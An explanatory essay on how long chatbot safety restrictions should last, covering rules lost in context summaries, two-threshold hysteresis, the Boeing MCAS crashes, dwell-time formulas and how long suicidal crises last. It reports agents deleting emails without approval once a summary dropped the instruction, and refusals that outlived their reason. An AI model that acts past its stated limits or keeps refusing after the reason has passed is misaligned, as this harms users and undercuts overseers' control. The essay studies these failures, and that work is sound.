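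With both layers, GPT-5.5 had no failures, and its rate of safe completion rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. For Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the condition alone cut the failure rate from 27.8% to 3.7%, and the code check alone cut it to 1.7%. Using both gave a failure rate of 1.9%, but the agent completed more tasks safely. A plain reminder in the prompt cut the failure rate only to 23.3%, so giving the agent the specific condition at the moment it applies seems to matter.

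### Rules lost in a summary

A rule can also disappear entirely from a long conversation. When the conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, many agents use compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the earlier conversation.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for the user's approval before deleting any. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary, and in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. In broader tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average, while a separate tool that collected the instructions and added them back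 kept more than 90%.

Stronger models have the same problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what not to do as they were to drop descriptions of what to build.

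Compaction could also end stale restrictions. If DeVilling's refusals came from the text of the conversation, a summary that left out the watermark request should have ended them. The same kind of omission would be risky for Dana, because a summary written to help with her spreadsheet might keep the overtime formula and drop her message about not seeing the point of going on.

### Why code, prompts and context give different lifetimes

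Software outside the model can keep a restriction in force for an exact period. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect only what the model tries to do. If a user bans a tool in the middle of a session, Claude can't use it from the next tool call on. The ban stays in full force however long the conversation continues, even if a summary of the conversation omits it.

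Code can enforce a restriction for an exact period, but only on things it can detect. It can easily choose a model, pause an account or block the deletion of a named file. Deciding whether a reply gives away a dangerous dose requires a monitor, which makes mistakes, so that restriction would be applied imperfectly while it lasted. Code also keeps enforcing restrictions that serve no purpose.

An instruction in a prompt lasts only while the model receives it and follows it. Whether the model keeps receiving it depends on where the designer puts it. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, placed the same rules in different parts of an agent's input and then compacted the conversation. Violations didn't increase when the rules were in the system prompt, which the software preserved. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rules were in a user's message, by 45 when they were in a memory entry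 and by 33 when they were in a tool's output.

To fix this, Chen kept a copy of the rule outside the summary and restored it after every compaction. Across seven models, this cut violations from 30% to zero and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious. In a smaller test on three models, they completed 99% of permitted actions with the restored rule, compared with 90% when the rule was part of the full conversation.

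But a model can receive an instruction and still not follow it, as the bullet points and the missing backups showed. Training reduces this problem. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for actions models already tend to refuse, such as destroying a live database. A temporary restriction that blocks something the model would normally do is more like the spending limit.

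Caution that a model infers from context has the least predictable lifetime, because there is no rule to store, repeat or switch off. It can persist while the alarming text remains in the conversation, weaken as other text accumulates, or disappear when a summary replaces the conversation.

This makes a restriction like Dana's hard to end completely. Suppose the service stores a limit on medication questions in its own database, adds the instruction to every request, and stops adding it on Friday. The limit ends on time, but her first message is still in the conversation, and the model may stay cautious because of it. Deleting the message would remove that caution, but it would also remove the best evidence the model has if she gets worse.

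## Why do restrictions switch on and off repeatedly, and how do two thresholds help?

Even when software applies a restriction correctly, the restriction may switch on and off repeatedly because the signal that triggers it keeps changing. Suppose a service uses the careful model whenever the monitor scores Dana's conversation above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the usual model otherwise. If the scores on four successive turns are 0.63, 0.57, 0.64 and 0.52, the model changes on every turn. This is called flapping, a term from network engineering, where routers can ignore an internet route that disappears and returns too often.

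Dana would get a gentle question about her safety, then a brisk correction to her formula, then another gentle question. If she is at risk, she would also get the careful model for only half of the conversation. A router that picks a model afresh for every message, as Turley described ChatGPT's doing in 2025, can cause this problem unless something keeps its choices stable.

### Noise and feedback

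A monitor's score can change even when the person's situation doesn't. A joke, a one-word reply or a remark about killing a frozen program can move it, and a language model acting as a monitor may score the same text differently each time. This noise is harmless while the score stays far from the threshold, but when the score is close, small changes push it back and forth across the threshold, and the restriction switches on and off repeatedly.

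Flapping can also happen without noise, because the restriction may change what the monitor measures. Suppose the monitor reads both sides of the conversation. The careful model steers Dana towards calmer subjects, so the score falls and the service releases the restriction. The usual model then follows her back to the darker subject, the score rises, and the careful model returns. The low score was accurate, but it only showed how the conversation goes with the restriction in place.

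A thermostat goes through the same cycle. The heating warms the room and switches off, then the room cools and the heating switches back on. A boiler can start a few times an hour without bothering anyone, but a person in distress is more likely to notice a chatbot's restrictions switching on and off.

### The Schmitt trigger

Electronics engineers have a standard remedy for noise. The Schmitt trigger, which the American scientist Otto Schmitt devised in the 1930s, is a circuit that turns a wavering voltage into a clean on or off signal. It has a high threshold and a low one. Applied to a restriction, the rule is:

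1. If the score is above the high threshold, switch the restriction on.
2. If the score is below the low threshold, switch it off.
3. If the score is in between, leave the restriction as it is.

The third line is what prevents flapping. Engineers call this behaviour hysteresis, and it gives the circuit a simple memory, because the result depends on where the score has been as well as where it is now. Here are eight invented scores for Dana under both kinds of rule:

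| Turn | Score | One threshold at 0.6 | On above 0.7, off below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | On | On |
| 2 | 0.58 | Off | On |
| 3 | 0.63 | On | On |
| 4 | 0.57 | Off | On |
| 5 | 0.64 | On | On |
| 6 | 0.52 | Off | On |
| 7 | 0.44 | Off | Off |
| 8 | 0.62 | On | Off |

The single threshold switches the restriction on or off seven times, compared with twice for the pair. Under the pair, the restriction is on at turn 3 and off at turn 8, although the scores are almost the same. By turn 8, Dana's score has already fallen low enough to end the restriction, and 0.62 isn't high enough to start a new one.

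### How much flapping a gap prevents

To calculate the benefit in a simplified case, suppose Dana's average score lies midway between the two thresholds, and each turn adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation s. About two thirds of her scores fall within s of the average. If the chance of a switch on each turn is p, the average wait for a switch is 1/p turns.

With one threshold at the midpoint, every score has an even chance of landing on the other side, so the restriction switches every 2 turns on average. With two thresholds, the score has to reach the far one before anything changes:

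| Thresholds | Chance of a switch on each turn | Average turns between switches |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the midpoint | 50% | 2 |
| Two, s either side | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| Two, 2s either side | 2.3% | 44 |

Doubling the gap between the two thresholds cuts the switching about sevenfold, because large deviations are much rarer than small ones under a bell curve. A single threshold causes the most switching when a user's average score is right at the threshold. Someone whose average was three standard deviations below it would trigger the restriction only about once in 740 turns, so repeated switching is mostly a problem for borderline users.

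But the gap doesn't reduce the total time a borderline user spends under the restriction. In all three rows, the restriction is on for half the turns in the long run, and a wider gap groups those turns into fewer, longer stretches. With thresholds 2s either side, an average stretch lasts 44 turns. Conversations in ShareChat averaged fewer than five turns, so most borderline users would stay in whichever mode they entered.

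### Late activation and late release

The gap also makes the system slower to respond to a real change. Suppose Dana's situation gets worse and her average score jumps from well below the thresholds to a new level above the midpoint. With the same independent noise, these are the average numbers of turns until the restriction starts, counting the turn on which it does:

| New average score | One threshold | Two, s either side | Two, 2s either side |
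|---|---|---|---|
| s above the midpoint | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 2s above | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 3s above | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A gap between the thresholds barely delays the restriction when the danger is obvious, but delays it much more when the signs are modest. In the top right cell, the restriction has a 42% chance of still not having started after five turns, by which time many conversations are over. The same numbers apply in reverse to lifting the restriction, so someone who has only partly calmed down would wait longest to get the usual model back.

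A designer who considers late activation more dangerous than late release can keep the original threshold for starting the restriction and set a lower one for ending it. Suppose the restriction starts above the midpoint and ends 2s below it. It then starts as quickly as it would with one threshold, but ends later. For a borderline user, the unrestricted stretches would average 2 turns and the restricted ones 44, so the restriction would be on about 96% of the time.

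That may be acceptable if the restriction only means a more careful model, but probably not if it means a paused account, especially since most flagged users are false alarms. The release threshold also has to be within reach of ordinary conversation. If Dana's questions about overtime average 2s above it, she'll wait 44 turns for a release she could have had almost at once.

### Correlated scores

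Real scores are rarely independent from one turn to the next. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation scores nearly the same text each time, so if it overestimates Dana's risk on one turn, it will probably do so on the next.

Flapping is rarer than calculated when the noise on consecutive turns is positively correlated. If that correlation is r, the chance that a score crosses a single threshold set at its average is arccos(r)/π per turn. This is 50% when r = 0, as in the table, and about 14% when r = 0.9, or one switch every 7 turns instead of every 2.

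Correlation also makes the delays worse. Suppose Dana's average rises to exactly the high threshold, so that each score has an even chance of triggering the restriction. If the noise is independent, the chance of missing her on two turns in a row is 25%. With r = 0.9 it is 43%, because the second score tends to repeat the first one's error. A designer who assumed independence would therefore choose a wider gap than needed to control flapping and underestimate how late the restriction would start.

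### When the restriction moves the score

The calculation fails completely when feedback causes the flapping. Suppose there is no noise, and Dana's score moves halfway towards 0.8 on every turn with the usual model and halfway towards 0.2 on every turn with the careful one. From a score of 0.6 with the careful model, it drops to 0.4. If the only threshold is 0.5, the usual model comes back, the score returns to 0.6, and the cycle repeats for as long as she keeps typing. Wider gaps slow it down:

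| Thresholds | Turns between switches |
|---|---|
| One, at 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 2 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | Never switches |

In the last row, the switching stops only because the score can no longer reach either threshold. If the restriction is off, nothing in this conversation will turn it on, and if it is on, it will stay on. A gap between the thresholds can slow or stop a feedback cycle, but it doesn't show whether Dana still needs the careful model.

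A minimum holding period would also slow the cycle without ending it. A better test for release would use evidence that the restriction affects less. For example, the service could have the usual model draft a reply without sending it, then score the draft with the monitor. Some feedback would remain, because Dana's messages also depend on the replies she has been getting, but this would test the model that is about to take over.

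### A comparison of gap sizes in image descriptions

The closest experiment on the size of the gap between thresholds concerns hallucination in vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used one threshold to start a correction and another to stop it while such a model was writing. It didn't study safety restrictions or distressed users.

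The correction, contrastive decoding, runs the model a second time on a distorted version of the input, such as an altered picture. It then lowers the scores of words that the distorted run favours, since those words may be guesses not based on the objects in the picture. Existing methods do this for every token, which can spoil correct descriptions.

HALMES is designed to apply the correction only where the model is likely to go wrong. At each step, a small neural network scores the most recent text for risk, based on how the model divides its attention between the image, the prompt and its own earlier words. The correction starts after a set number of scores above the high threshold and stops after a set number below the low one. These counts work like the short delays that keep some hospital alarms from sounding at a momentary reading.

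Hu and colleagues compared four gaps between the thresholds, using the model Qwen3VL-8B and one form of contrastive decoding:

| Gap | Descriptions with a hallucination | Share of mentioned objects that weren't there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 8.8% |
| 0.10 | 31% | 7.3% |
| 0.15 | 46% | 8.9% |

A gap of 0.10 did best, but the narrower and wider gaps both did slightly worse than no gap at all. It is hard to see why hysteresis would help only at 0.10. One possible explanation is that changing the gap also moved the point at which the correction started, since the researchers chose a new pair of thresholds for each gap. They picked the pair that caught the most hallucinations while keeping the false-positive rate within 5%.

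The difference could also be due to chance. The rates in the middle column are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 images, and with so few images a ten-point difference could easily be luck. On a separate set of 300 images, with the same model and the same form of contrastive decoding, HALMES and the always-on correction both had a hallucination rate of 37.3%. HALMES did much better with another model, InternVL3.5-8B, where the rate fell from 38.7% to 28.0%.

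The false-positive limit seems to matter at least as much as the gap. With the gap fixed at 0.10, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increased the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 31% to 46%.

The evidence that timing matters is stronger. HALMES applied the correction at about 70% of steps. In a test on 100 images, an average of 32.4% of its outputs across five forms of contrastive decoding contained a hallucinated object, compared with 36.4% when the correction was always on. Applying the correction at a random 70% of steps gave 36.9%, so the improvement came from choosing the right moments rather than from correcting less often.

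For chatbot restrictions, the main lesson of the experiment is that a wider gap isn't necessarily better. The experiment compared errors, not the number of switches, so it can't show how much flapping each gap prevented. HALMES's corrections also change the text that the next risk score depends on, which creates a feedback loop. And HALMES works token by token, while a restriction like Dana's might last for days.

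The thresholds may not carry over to a new model either. When Hu and colleagues used a detector trained on InternVL3.5-8B to monitor Qwen3VL-8B, the false-positive rate was 34%, compared with 13% for a detector trained on Qwen3VL-8B itself. A company that replaces its chatbot every few months could have the same problem if its monitor reads the model's internal activity.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Noise and feedback explain repeated switching when the monitor is roughly right on average. A system can also switch on repeatedly because its signal stays wrong, as happened in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

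The system was MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). It lowers the aircraft's nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets too high. It does this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), the 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow, so Boeing added MCAS to correct this.

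The original version of MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which move the stabilizer back. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance.

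On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had fitted the sensor the day before, and nobody had noticed the error. At one point in the flight, the left sensor showed the nose 18 degrees above the airflow while the right one showed it 3 degrees below.

In the last six and a half minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. It would move the nose down for a few seconds, the captain would trim it back up and release the switch, and a few seconds later MCAS would start again. For about five minutes his corrections roughly kept pace. About a minute before the end, he asked the first officer to take over. The first officer's corrections were shorter, and twice he trimmed up for only one or two seconds after eight seconds of nose-down movement.

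The stabilizer setting fell in less than a minute from 5.4 units to 0.3, almost the nose-down end of its scale. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The previous flight had the same faulty sensor and the same repeated activations, but its crew turned off power to the stabilizer motor with a pair of cutout switches and landed safely. In chatbot terms, they replaced a five-second release with a latch.

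In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board, after another faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor's vane and broken it off.

MCAS switched on and off repeatedly, as in flapping, but the sensor signal barely changed. With a working sensor, MCAS lowers the nose, which lowers the reading, so MCAS stops. With an error of 21 degrees, the reading could stay high however the aircraft moved. The pilots' trim ended each activation but didn't correct the sensor, so the error was still there when the five seconds were up.

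MCAS reset when the angle of attack fell below a threshold, but using the trim switch also reset it, even if the angle hadn't changed. A chatbot restriction would have the same flaw if a user could dismiss it with a click while the monitor kept rechecking the same flagged message. Claude's apps come close to this when a user switches back from the fallback model, although the result is another fallback rather than a crash.

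### What Boeing changed

After the redesigned MCAS activates, it can't activate again until the sensed angle of attack has fallen well below the activation threshold and then risen past it again. This rule, a form of hysteresis, would have prevented most of the activations on Flight 610, because the faulty reading stayed high and MCAS couldn't have re-armed. But it could still have activated once in error and moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

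Boeing therefore added protections that don't depend on the thresholds. To check whether a reading is credible, the software now compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing's *737 max software updates* lists this comparison separately from the rule that limits MCAS to one input per event.

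The software also handles noise separately. When the sensors agree, it uses the median of the two current readings and its previous result. If those are 1, 2 and 4, it uses 2. According to the FAA, this reduces the effect of small oscillations in one sensor. It wouldn't have prevented the crash of Flight 610, because the faulty sensor's readings were steadily wrong.

Finally, Boeing limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total, so that pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. The FAA doesn't expect this limit to be needed, because the other changes should stop MCAS first.

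### Why a wider gap can't correct a wrong score

A chatbot's monitor can be as consistently wrong as that sensor. If a novelist is drafting a murder scene and the monitor scores every turn at 0.8, the restriction will last until the scene is finished, and lowering the release threshold can only prolong it.

Much smaller errors can have the same effect. Suppose Dana's overtime questions should score 0.3, but a spreadsheet column headed "terminated" adds 0.25 to every reading, bringing her score to 0.55. A single threshold at 0.6 would lift her restriction immediately, but thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 would keep it in place for as long as the column was there. The wider the gap between thresholds, the smaller the error that can keep a restriction in place. Hysteresis therefore helps when a monitor's errors are random, but makes the problem worse when they consistently raise the score.

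The closest equivalent of Boeing's comparison would be a second monitor that works differently from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same examples would probably make the same mistake about Dana's spreadsheet, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. Pairing a monitor that reads only Dana's own messages with one that reads everything, including files, would be more likely to expose the error.

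The service would still need a rule for when its monitors disagree, and Boeing's rule would suit it poorly. Boeing could disable MCAS when the sensors disagreed because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. If a service dropped the careful model whenever two monitors disagreed about suicide risk, it would remove the protection in the cases that were hardest to judge. It might do better to keep the careful model and ask a person to review the conversation.

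Boeing's limit on total movement is easier to copy, because it reduces the harm even if nobody knows which signal is right. For Dana, the equivalent might be a rule that no restriction can block the crisis line or her overtime formula, however often the monitor triggers it.

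## How long must a system stay in one mode to remain stable?

A wider gap between thresholds makes a restriction switch less often, but it doesn't determine how slow the switching must be for the system to remain stable. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has a formula for a minimum dwell time. If a system stays in each mode at least that long before switching again, the switching itself won't drive it out of control. The proofs concern equations and machines, and nobody has proved a similar result for a conversation with a person.

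The formula applies to switched systems, which follow one rule at a time and sometimes change to another. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, by Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, gives the example of a car with a manual gearbox. The accelerator changes the car's speed differently in each gear, and the driver decides when to change gear. In Dana's case, the gears would be the usual model and the careful one.

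### How two stable modes can be unstable together

A mode is stable if the system settles down when it stays in that mode. Switching between two stable modes can still make the system unstable.

Suppose, for illustration, that two numbers describe Dana's state, her distress and her irritation with the chatbot. With either model, both numbers halve on every turn, but each model also adds to one of them. The careful model asks more questions the more distressed she is, and the questions annoy her, so it adds her distress from the previous turn to her irritation. The usual model is brisk, which upsets her when she is already annoyed, so it adds her irritation from the previous turn to her distress.

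If both numbers start at 10 and the careful model answers, her distress falls to 5 and her irritation rises to 15. If the careful model stays, the irritation soon fades as well. If the usual model takes over immediately, it turns the irritation into distress, which jumps to 17.5. This table gives the sum of the two numbers, starting with the careful model:

| Model changes | Start | Turn 4 | Turn 8 | Turn 12 |
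|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Every 3 turns | 20 | 13.8 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| Every 2 turns | 20 | 16.3 | 18.2 | 20.4 |
| Every turn | 20 | 36.3 | 77.0 | 163.4 |

Either model would calm Dana if it stayed in place. Switching between them every turn makes her steadily more distressed. Switching every two turns does too, after an early drop in her distress.

Textbooks usually show the same effect with two spirals. In TalTech's lecture slides *Stability of Hybrid Systems*, each mode carries a point around the centre and slowly inwards, one along a tall, narrow spiral and the other along a short, wide one. The mode changes whenever the point crosses an axis, so that the point always follows the part of a spiral that leads outwards. Each quarter turn roughly triples its distance from the centre. With the two modes swapped, the same rule would bring the point inwards much faster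 than either mode alone. Shorten and colleagues note that well-timed switching can sometimes make a system stable even when its modes are unstable on their own.

### Deriving the minimum dwell time

To prove that a mode is stable, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from rest as a single number. The number is zero at rest and positive everywhere else, and it keeps falling while the mode is running. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves much like this.

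Two modes may need two different functions. In Dana's example, 8 × distress² + irritation² works for the careful model, and distress² + 8 × irritation² works for the usual model. The value of each function at least halves on every turn its model answers. But when the model changes, the function changes too, and the same distress and irritation can give a value up to eight times as high.

A stretch of T turns followed by a switch therefore multiplies the value by at most 8/2ᵀ. This factor is below 1 when T is more than 3, so her distress and irritation will fade if at least four turns separate any two switches.

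The general derivation is the same. Suppose the function shrinks at rate λ per turn within a mode and can jump by a factor of up to μ at each switch. If its value is V just after one switch, then T turns later, just after the next switch, it is at most:

μ × e^(−λT) × V

The value falls from one switch to the next if μ × e^(−λT) is less than 1. Taking logarithms gives the condition:

T > ln(μ) / λ

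*Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains the idea in terms of energy. Each switch can inject some, and slow switching gives it time to dissipate.

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per turn, the minimum stay in each mode is 1.39 / 0.5, or about 2.8 turns. Switching every 2 turns multiplies the function by up to 1.47 each time, so after ten switches it could be 48 times its original size. Switching every 3 turns multiplies it by at most 0.89, so after ten switches it is at most a third of its original size.

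The 1.47 is a worst-case figure, so it doesn't prove that switching every 2 turns is unstable. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In Dana's example, the formula requires more than three turns, yet the table shows her numbers falling when the model changes every three turns. If a single function shrinks in both modes, μ is 1 and the minimum is zero, so the service could change models on every message without causing instability.

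### Average dwell time and short bursts

A fixed minimum forbids even one quick switch, which is stricter than necessary. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that the switching only has to be slow on average. Their rule limits the number of switches N in any period of length T:

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ

Here τ is the average dwell time, and N₀, the chatter bound, allows for short bursts of switching. With N₀ = 3 and τ = 4 turns, a restriction could switch up to five times in eight turns. Several of those switches could happen on consecutive turns, provided the restriction switched less often afterwards.

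The theorem guarantees that a long enough average exists for any suitable set of stable modes, but gives no number for it. The earlier derivation can supply one. N switches multiply the function by at most μ to the power N, while T turns shrink it by e^(−λT). Putting in the limit on N gives:

V after T turns ≤ μ^N₀ × e^(−(λ − ln(μ)/τ)T) × V at the start

This shrinks in the long run if τ is greater than ln(μ)/λ, the same minimum as before. The burst only adds the constant factor μ^N₀, which doesn't affect whether the system settles.

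It could matter a lot to Dana, though. With μ = 4 and N₀ = 3, the constant is 64. If switches average 4 turns apart, the formula can't guarantee that she is better off than at the start until turn 28. Most of the conversations that Yan and colleagues collected ended long before that.

A designer also can't assume that a minimum time between switches found by testing will be long enough as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample in which a time that is long enough as a fixed minimum is too short as an average. The value ln(μ)/λ is safe for both uses because its derivation covers both, but a value from an experiment with evenly spaced switches may not be.

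### How hysteresis can slow switching enough

Hysteresis can produce a dwell time without a timer, because the score has to cross the whole gap between the thresholds before the mode changes back. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove that if the score's speed is limited, the crossing takes at least the width of the gap divided by the score's top speed.

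A gap between thresholds can't by itself guarantee a minimum number of turns between switches, because nothing limits how much a monitor's score can change in one turn. One sentence from Dana could move her score from 0.2 to 0.9. If the score could move by at most 0.1 per turn, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 would guarantee two turns between switches, and guaranteeing the 2.8 turns in the worked case would require a gap of 0.28.

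Control engineers developed hysteresis switching for a slightly different problem. Software called a supervisor keeps an error score for each controller a machine could use, and normally selects the one with the lowest. If two scores are nearly equal, it could switch between those controllers endlessly. An algorithm by Middleton and colleagues avoids this by switching only when another controller's score is lower by a set margin. *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control* (Morse, Mayne and Goodwin, 1992) re-examined the algorithm and applied it more widely.

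According to *Control Using Logic-Based Switching* (Morse, 1995), the switching then stops after a finite time if every score either settles or grows without limit and at least one stays bounded. Noise usually breaks the last condition because the errors keep adding up. Supervisors therefore have to discount old errors, and once they do, the switching may never stop.

Hespanha and Morse showed that it can still be slow on average if the margin is a percentage. The supervisor changes controller only when the current score is at least 1 + h times the lowest one. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, prove a limit on the number of switches by counting returns. With scores scaled so that they never fall, the supervisor can leave a controller and come back to it only after that controller's score has grown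 by a factor of at least 1 + h. If the lowest score grows by a factor of G, the number of switches among m controllers is at most:

1 + m + m × ln(G) / ln(1 + h)

With two controllers, a 50% margin and a tenfold growth in the lowest score, there can be at most 14 switches. A 100% margin lowers the maximum to 9. If the supervisor forgets old errors at rate f, the same argument gives an average dwell time of ln(1 + h) / (2fm). Slower forgetting or a wider margin makes switching slower, while with more controllers it can be faster.

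### When a minimum dwell time delays help

A timer is simpler because it guarantees the dwell time however fast the score changes. Its main disadvantage, as Hespanha and colleagues point out, is that the active controller's performance may become unacceptable before the timer allows a change. In some nonlinear systems, the state can even diverge to infinity while the supervisor waits.

If both modes had a three-turn minimum, the service couldn't return Dana to the careful model for three turns after lifting her restriction, even if she wrote that she had taken an overdose. The obvious solution is to apply the minimum only to the restricted mode and let the service impose the restriction at any time.

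The formula can accommodate this, but the minimum restriction gets longer. Each full cycle contains two switches, so with μ = 4 and λ = 0.5, the restricted and unrestricted stretches together must last more than 5.5 turns. If the usual model might answer only once before the next trigger, the restriction has to last at least five turns instead of three.

*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a condition that requires no minimum time. Each mode has its own Lyapunov function, and whenever the system enters a mode, the value of that mode's function must be lower than when the system last left that mode. The system will then stay near its rest point if it starts near enough. Using this condition to end a restriction would let the usual model return once Dana was measurably better than when it last handed over to the careful model, whether that took one turn or fifty.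 The condition would be a bad rule for starting a restriction, because the careful model could return only if she was better than when the last restriction ended.

### Dwell-time results for AI systems

Eslami and Yu come closest to applying the formula to AI. They study AI agents that choose between controllers for physical systems such as vehicles and robots, and they add two complications.

First, an agent may adapt its own settings while it is switching. This reduces the system's settling rate, λ, by an amount a, so the bound becomes ln(μ) / (λ − a). In the worked case, an a of 0.2 raises the minimum from 2.8 to 4.6 turns. If a reaches 0.5, the formula can't guarantee stability at any switching speed.

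Delay has the same effect, whether it comes from sensing, reasoning or waiting for a tool. By analogy, a chatbot service whose monitor scores messages late, or whose models keep updating their memory of the user, would have to switch modes less often to remain stable.

In a simulation with two stable modes and no delay or adaptation, Eslami and Yu's formula gave a minimum average of 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. The match is close, but the simulated system had only two variables and known equations. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the formula's constants may be hard to verify for decisions made by large language models.

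*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) applies Hespanha and Morse's hysteresis formula to agents that manage company software. With eight modes, a 10% margin and a forgetting rate of 0.0005 per second, the formula gives an average of about 12 seconds between switches. It would give 48 seconds with two modes. Goujon treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it hasn't been established that an agent meets the formula's assumptions. The example doesn't show that 12 seconds is long enough, since that depends on how quickly the modes settle.

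Research on dialogue addresses the question less directly. *Drift No More?* (2025) treats language models' drift during long conversations as a random process with restoring forces that keep the drift within bounds. These forces are the closest thing to λ in this research, but they describe the chatbot's behaviour rather than the recovery of a person in distress, and they give no dwell time.

*MTRouter* (2026) measured how often routers switch between language models during tasks with many steps. After an error, its router kept the same model about 90% of the time on the ScienceWorld benchmark and 81% on HLE, compared with 38% and 66% for a competing router, Router-R1. MTRouter was also more likely to recover on the next turn. This suggests that changing models immediately is often a poor response to a bad turn. But the two routers learned to choose models in different ways, so the benefit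 may have come from better choices rather than from waiting. The result also may not apply to safety restrictions, because an error in a task is very different from a sign of danger.

### Does the formula apply to a conversation?

To use the formula for Dana, a service would need a Lyapunov function for her conversation and values for λ and μ. Nobody has validated any of these for a dialogue. The monitor's score is not a reliable substitute, because it measures what she writes rather than how she is, and it can fall just because she changed the subject.

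Guessing the constants doesn't help much, because the minimum depends heavily on them. With μ = 4, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the minimum from 2.8 turns to 28, and both values of λ seem plausible for a person calming down.

The formula also assumes that each mode is stable, which here means that Dana would calm down with either model if it stayed long enough. If the usual model makes her worse, the formula doesn't apply, and the careful model should stay. The formula doesn't account for a phone call that upsets her halfway through, either. Control theorists can treat such events as outside disturbances, and *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) treats a language model's own errors this way. But those results guarantee only that a system stays within limits that depend on the size of the disturbance, and there is no known limit on how much bad news could upset her.

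Even with perfect constants, the formula would give only a minimum duration. A restriction that never ended would satisfy it, and in the table of Dana's distress and irritation, never switching gave the best result. The formula leaves out the harm of withholding the usual model from someone who was only tired, so we can't use it to tell when a restriction has gone on too long.

A stable system can still pass through a dangerous state before it settles, as the possible 64-fold rise after a burst of switching shows. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that engineers use Lyapunov functions to show that a system settles and a separate tool, barrier functions, to show that it never leaves a safe region. When the two goals conflict, *Physical AI* gives safety priority over settling.

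*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) applies a barrier to a language model's text generation. The barrier's guarantee depends on a mathematical condition that developers must check for each trained model. The barrier also covers only the model's text, and a safe reply doesn't guarantee that the reader is safe.

The reason for the formula still applies to chatbots. A switch can have after-effects, such as Dana's irritation at being questioned, and another switch before they fade can add to them. A service could test for these effects by changing models at random points in simulated conversations and counting the turns until the replies and scores match those in conversations without a change. If the difference usually disappears within two turns, a minimum of three would be reasonable. If there is no difference, the service doesn't need a minimum for this purpose.

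Such a test should include irregular switching. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) explains that a system with two variables is stable if it is stable in each mode alone and under every repeating pattern of switches. As its title indicates, this isn't true of systems in general, and a conversation surely has more than two variables. A service that tested only one switch every three turns could miss the effects of the burst of switches that a real user would cause.

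## How long does the danger behind a trigger last?

Control theory can set a minimum time between switches, but the formula doesn't account for how long Dana is in danger, which depends on the kind of danger. A suicidal crisis may ease within hours, while someone who plans to hurt another person may keep planning for months. A seven-day restriction could be far too long for the suicidal crisis and too short for the planned violence.

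### From the first thought to an attempt

A widely quoted figure for the length of a suicidal crisis is ten minutes. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these, 39 (47.6%) reported that ten minutes or less had passed between the first thought of suicide in that episode and the attempt, and 61 (74.4%) reported ten minutes or less between the decision and the attempt. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

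Other studies found a similar spread. *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, by Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, found a median of 30 minutes among Indian patients, with the middle half of answers between 5 minutes and 2 hours. ScienceAlert reported on a study in which most patients said they had attempted suicide either less than five minutes or more than three hours after deciding to, so an average would describe hardly any of them.

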